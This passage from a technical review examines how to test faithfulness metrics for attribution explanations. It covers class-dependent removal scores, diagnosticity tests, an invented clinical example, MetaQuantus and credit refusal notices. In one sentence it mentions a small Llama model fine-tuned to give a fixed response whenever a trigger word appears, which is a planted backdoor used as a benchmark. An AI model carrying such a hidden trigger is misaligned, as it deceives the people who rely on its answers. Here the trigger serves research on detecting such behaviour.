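Their results on agreement between metrics seem to cover only photographs, so they don't show whether agreement differs by data type. The reported significance levels are consistent with using only the 35 combinations of an image model and a method, without the reviews. Two pairs of metrics agreed most closely, with correlations of 0.58 and −0.59. The negative correlation also indicates agreement, because lower is better for one metric in that pair. Several other correlations were close to zero, so a method's rank depends on the choice of metric even when the data stay the same.

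Li and colleagues also tested explanations known to be bad, by scoring random heat maps on ResNet-50.

| Metric (higher is better) | Random pixels | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence, most important pixels removed first | 0.599 | 0.628 | 0.709 |
| Same, minus the fall when the least important go first | 0.008 | 0.424 | 0.377 |
| Match with the planted patch | 0.078 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

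The first metric barely separates Grad-CAM from random pixels, since removing almost any pixels lowers the model's confidence. The second metric corrects for this, and the gap becomes large. The test covers only one image model, so it doesn't show whether either metric would give a poor score to random words in a review.

### Scores that favour one class

A score can also work for one class and fail for another within the same dataset. This happens when the replacement value resembles one of the classes.

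In an invented example, a model monitors a machine using four sensor readings. All four are zero when the machine is healthy, and a fault changes one of them to 3. The model is 95% confident of a fault when one reading is 3, and 95% confident that the machine is healthy otherwise. The evaluator removes a reading by setting it to zero, then compares the model's confidence in its original prediction after removing the least relevant reading with its confidence after removing the most relevant one. The attribution is perfect for both the healthy and the faulty machine.

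| Recording | Confidence, least relevant removed | Confidence, most relevant removed | Score (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty: 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Healthy: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

A healthy machine's readings are all zero, so replacing them with zero can't change the prediction "healthy", and every attribution for a healthy machine scores zero. Replacing readings with 3 instead still gives a score of zero, because the prediction then changes no matter which reading the evaluator replaces. The average score therefore depends on how common faults are. A perfect attribution scores 0.45 if half the machines are faulty, but only 0.09 if a tenth are. A removal-based score could look much worse on a rare disease than on a balanced set of photographs, even if the attributions were equally good.

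Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real data in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. They used the same kind of score on four time series datasets, with two models, five attribution methods and several replacement values. On FordA, which has two classes, one method averaged 0.205 when the replacement value was zero. Their results imply that the method scored about 0.41 on one class and about zero on the other. The replacement values with the highest average scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

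The results also depended on the replacement value. With −1 instead of zero, the lower of the two class scores on FordA fell from about zero to −0.09. A negative score means that removing the least relevant points did more damage than removing the most relevant ones. Baer and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to associate certain values with certain classes.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, a follow-up by the same researchers, used artificial signals in which the part that distinguished the classes was known. In each of its eight datasets, the two classes contained the same pattern, such as a wave or a rising trend, at different strengths or lengths. Attributions matched the known location better for the stronger or longer pattern in seven datasets, but the removal-based score was better for the weaker or shorter one in six.

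The table gives the results for one method, Feature Occlusion, on the datasets where the wave or trend differed in strength. The replacement value was zero. A match of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

| Pattern and model | Match: weak pattern | Match: strong pattern | Removal score: weak pattern | Removal score: strong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, ResNet | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
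| Wave, InceptionTime | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Trend, ResNet | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Trend, InceptionTime | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

For the wave on ResNet, the two scores give opposite answers on which class has the better attributions. For the trend, changing the model changes which class gets the better removal score, even though the signals, attribution method and replacement value stay the same. This fits the hypothesis that the score depends on which class a model assigns to a flattened signal, which can differ between models.

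The removal score may not cause all of the disagreement. The known answer covers the whole pattern, but a model may need only part of it, such as the edge of a sudden jump. An attribution that correctly highlights only that edge would get a low match score. Across individual signals, the average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class, so a good removal score was weak evidence that an attribution had found the right place.

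### The comparison that these studies leave out

None of these benchmarks uses the same detector of encoding or spurious features across images, tables, clinical records and generated text. *M4* comes closest for spurious features with its planted patches, but these appear only in photographs.

Tests of individual detectors, such as STRIPE-X, cover only part of this range, and combining separate studies doesn't solve the problem. For example, Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words and Adebayo and colleagues' tests with hospital tags used different scoring methods, so we can't tell from their results whether a spurious feature is harder to detect in an X-ray than in a review.

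## How can an evaluation be checked before it is used on new data?

No benchmark covers every combination of data, model and attribution method, so someone with a new dataset should test the evaluation on it first. The test requires pairs of explanations where the tester already knows which is better. A useful evaluation usually gives that one the better score.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) calls this property diagnosticity and defines it as the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. The paper estimates it for six metrics on text classifiers by pairing real attributions with random scores for the same text, assuming that the real attribution is more faithful. This assumption may occasionally be wrong, but the paper proves that the resulting error is less than $\varepsilon$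 if the assumption holds with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ for every pair.

Random scores are easy to beat. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) made harder pairs for explanations that language models write in words. It edited a model so that one version stores Berlin as the capital of France and another stores London. Both versions deny that the capital is Paris, so each version's explanation is coherent but unfaithful to the other version. All seven metrics tested often failed to beat a random baseline. To make similar pairs for attributions, an evaluator could pair a model's own attribution with that of a second model that makes the same predictions from different columns.

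### The procedure

1. Write down what a reader should be able to conclude from the explanation, such as "the model uses these columns, and their values are enough to anticipate its answer".
2. Build or find a model whose use of the features is certain, on data as close as possible to the new data.
3. Take a good explanation and damage it in steps. Selbæk and Hammer recommend damaging the explanation and not the data, because a change to the data could also change which explanation is right.
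4. Add a worthless explanation that ignores the model, and an encoding one that gives away the answer through its choice of irrelevant columns.
5. Decide what success rate the metric must reach.
6. Score every explanation and count how often the better one in each pair wins. Guessing gives 50%.

The worthless explanation's score also provides a baseline for interpreting other scores. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP's faithfulness on a tabular wine dataset, measured as a rank correlation, was only 0.20 to 0.35. Random attributions scored about zero, so even these low scores were well above that baseline.

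### An invented clinical example

Suppose a hospital wants to evaluate explanations of a heart disease model. All the figures are invented. The table has five columns: troponin, a cardiac scan, a chest X-ray, height and hair colour. Troponin and the two images are each abnormal in half the patients, independently of each other. If troponin is abnormal, the risk depends only on the cardiac scan and is 90% for an abnormal scan and 10% for a normal one. If troponin is normal, the risk depends only on the chest X-ray, with the same percentages. Height and hair colour are unrelated to everything else. The hospital randomly draws a yes-or-no answer for each patient using the model's probability.

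It then writes four explanations:

- **Complete:** troponin and the image that decides the risk.
- **Partial:** the cardiac scan for every patient.
- **Worthless:** height for every patient.
- **Encoding:** height if the risk is 90%, hair colour if it is 10%.

The complete explanation should score better than the partial one, and the partial one should score better than the other two, which show only columns the model does not use.

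The hospital is considering two metrics. Each gives the selected values to a second model and records the probability that this model assigns to the patient's answer. For the surrogate score, the second model has trained on randomly hidden columns. For the retrained score, it has trained on the explanation's own selections, so it can learn from which columns are missing. If both models estimate probabilities perfectly, a patient with abnormal troponin, an abnormal cardiac scan and the answer "yes" gets these scores:

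| Explanation | Surrogate score | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partial | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Worthless | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The hospital repeats this for 100 patients. The answer matches the deciding image for 91 of them and the cardiac scan for 71. These two numbers determine how often each metric orders a pair correctly.

| Pair, better explanation first | Surrogate score | Retrained score |
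|---|---|---|
| Complete, partial | 91 | 91 |
| Complete, worthless | 91 | 91 |
| Partial, worthless | 71 | 71 |
| Partial, encoding | 71 | 9 |

An approximate 95% interval for a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent patients is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The resulting intervals are 85% to 97% for 91 correct, 62% to 80% for 71, and 3% to 15% for 9. The hospital had decided to accept a metric only if every interval was entirely above 50%. The surrogate score passes, but the hospital must reject the retrained score, which rates irrelevant columns above the cardiac scan for 91 of the 100 patients. A test that used only the worthless explanation would not have revealed this fault.

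With 14 correct out of only 20 patients, the interval would run from just under 50% to 90%, so the hospital couldn't rule out guessing. Ten records from one patient are not ten independent tests. The interval applies only to this model and this table. To draw conclusions about tables in general, Selbæk and Hammer averaged the results within each of their 13 tables and treated each table as one observation.

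The surrogate score can pass this test and still miss some kinds of encoding. For the same 91 patients, for example, it ranks an explanation that shows only the deciding image and hides troponin above one that always shows troponin. If doctors need to interpret the selected values without knowing how the method chose them, the hospital should reject the surrogate score too and test STRIPE-X. STRIPE-X gives one score to a whole explanation method, so the hospital would have to count correct orderings over separate groups of patients.

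### Models with known behaviour

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made models and synthetic data for such tests. For tables, Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has one simple behaviour. In one network, one column cancels the effect of another, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has taken a drug against fever. In another, a category (a control-flow feature) determines how much weight a number gets. For images and text, the networks are trained, so their behaviour is less certain. The text model is a small Llama model fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears.

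The package tests attribution methods, but an evaluator can also use its correct attributions to test metrics, by checking whether a metric scores them highest. These attributions come from replacing features with a baseline, usually zero. A metric that uses a different baseline may therefore score other attributions higher even if it isn't faulty.

Such tests can also expose software errors. One hand-built network has columns that can't affect the predicted class. DeepLIFT, an attribution method, should assign these columns zero attribution, but the version in the Captum library had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When they followed the original description of DeepLIFT, the error fell to zero.

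### Small and large disturbances

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, which tests a metric without needing a correct explanation to compare against. It adds noise to the input or to the model's weights and checks how the metric's results change. If the noise is small enough to leave the predicted class unchanged, the metric's scores and its ranking of attribution methods should stay much the same. If the noise is large enough to change the predicted class, the scores should change and usually get worse. MetaQuantus rates each of these four properties from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings.

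On a large collection of photographs, no metric scored close to 1. Pixel-Flipping, a deletion score, averaged 0.70 and Faithfulness Correlation averaged 0.48. After small disturbances, Faithfulness Correlation gave an attribution method the same rank only about a third of the time, which is no better than ranking the three tested methods at random.

The average is hard to interpret because one of its four parts is a p-value, from a test of whether scores changed systematically after a small disturbance. If the disturbance has no systematic effect, p-values average about one half, so a metric could behave well and still score far below 1 on this part. Fifteen of the 20 published values for this part lie between 0.45 and 0.60.

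Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. The complexity score, for example, ranked the attribution methods identically after every small disturbance, but it measures only how concentrated an attribution is. MetaQuantus includes no encoding explanation, so it can't show whether a metric gives one a good score. Its published tests cover only images, and the noise it adds would need to change for other data. Adding a small random number to a yes-or-no column, for instance, creates a value that no patient has.

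### Known cues in real records

Synthetic tables usually lack the correlations and informative missing values of hospital records. A semi-synthetic test keeps both by adding a known cue to real data. The evaluator could add an admission code that matches the outcome for most training patients, train a model, then change the code in new records. If many predictions change, the model relies on the code.

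The evaluator can then take an attribution that ranks the code highly and swap the code's score with that of a column the model doesn't use. A good metric should score the original attribution higher than the swapped one. The evaluator should repeat the test with a model that doesn't use the code, and the swapped attribution should then score higher. This second test matters because heat maps of X-rays with planted tags highlighted the tag even when the model didn't use it.

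An evaluator can also keep the real columns and generate the outcomes from a known rule, as Ellinson and colleagues did with credit-card data. The evaluator still has to check what the trained model relies on.

### Do artificial cues predict anything about natural ones?

A metric can pass a check that uses an artificial cue but fail one that uses a natural cue. A planted cue is often easier to find because it sits in one place and predicts the label almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation for attribution methods, but argue that only constructed models are guaranteed to match the expected answer. They add that their networks imitate behaviour found in practice, and that they include trained networks for comparison.

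Lee and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. On hand-built networks with cancelling columns, a sampling version of SHAP had an average error of 0.055, against 0.175 for Integrated Gradients. On trained networks, the two methods had similar errors, 0.068 and 0.060. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which makes it easier for gradient methods to detect. In the text test, Feature Ablation scored 1.00 for finding the trigger word in one version of the Llama model and 0.08 in the other, but the five methods ranked in the same order in both.

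Failing a check is stronger evidence than passing one. Selbæk and Hammer argue that a metric that ranks a shuffled explanation above the intact one isn't measuring faithfulness, even if the design of the test favours some metrics. A pass shows only that the evaluation works for cues similar to the planted one. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise matching the planted cue to the fault under investigation. They consider this especially practical for text, where many natural cues are also single words or fixed phrases. Imitating the effect of a different scanner is harder.

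The evaluator can also weaken the planted cue step by step until the metric stops detecting it. If the suspected natural cue is weaker than the weakest planted cue the metric detected, the earlier passes are little evidence that the metric will detect the natural one.

### Which claim should the metric test?

A metric can order every damaged explanation correctly and still test the wrong claim for the purpose. To make these claims explicit, Shanklin and colleagues write each faithfulness score in the same form:

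$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ determines what counts in favour of the explanation $e$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results.

| Score | Altered inputs, $\nu$ | Counts in the explanation's favour, $\ell$ | Combination, $\mathcal{A}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The attribution predicts the change in output | Average |
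| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Groups with higher attribution lower the output more | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The output falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | The output stays high | Single comparison |

The proof that rankings can reverse uses one model with four features and three attributions of the same prediction. One attribution has the best infidelity (0, against 25.5 and 28), another has the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 14 and 15). The three scores measure different properties, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is faulty. For example, a list of two features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the evaluator needs to choose between these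 meanings based on the setting.

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with the notices that United States lenders send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons in a notice. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile the lender would approve, and uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

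The purpose of a lender's refusal notice gives good grounds for choosing the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and should help the applicant see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. The official interpretation of the regulation supports a reference near the threshold less firmly, because its examples include comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants.

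The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting just one of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

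Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both appear to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule for handling such interactions, and they leave the choice of $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ for credit notices to future work. A lender that wants to check a metric must therefore decide how to treat interactions before it can say which of two notices is better.

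### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. A study should state which output it explains, since a probability and the raw score behind it can give different attributions. It should also state what counts as a feature, for example whether the categories of one column are grouped, and whether it rescaled or cut off the attribution scores before displaying them. It should give the baseline, the rule for removing features, the sampling method, the number of samples and the random seeds. Finally, it should report the method's mathematical guarantees, a randomisation check, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses for the kind of data used.

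The report should give every setting of the evaluation metrics that could change the result. Selbæk and Hammer, for instance, state that they calculated faithfulness correlation using 50 random groups, each containing 30% of the features, and replaced feature values with the training average. A study of several kinds of data should list the settings for each, as *DeepFaith* does.

Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed checklist, for a credit-risk model with 14 columns, reports an infidelity of 0.012 and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It gives no measure of stability, although the checklist asks for one. It also gives no score for a worthless explanation, so readers can't tell whether 0.012 is good. Reporting that score, with the number of correctly ordered pairs and its interval, would let readers judge whether the metric works on the data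 in question.
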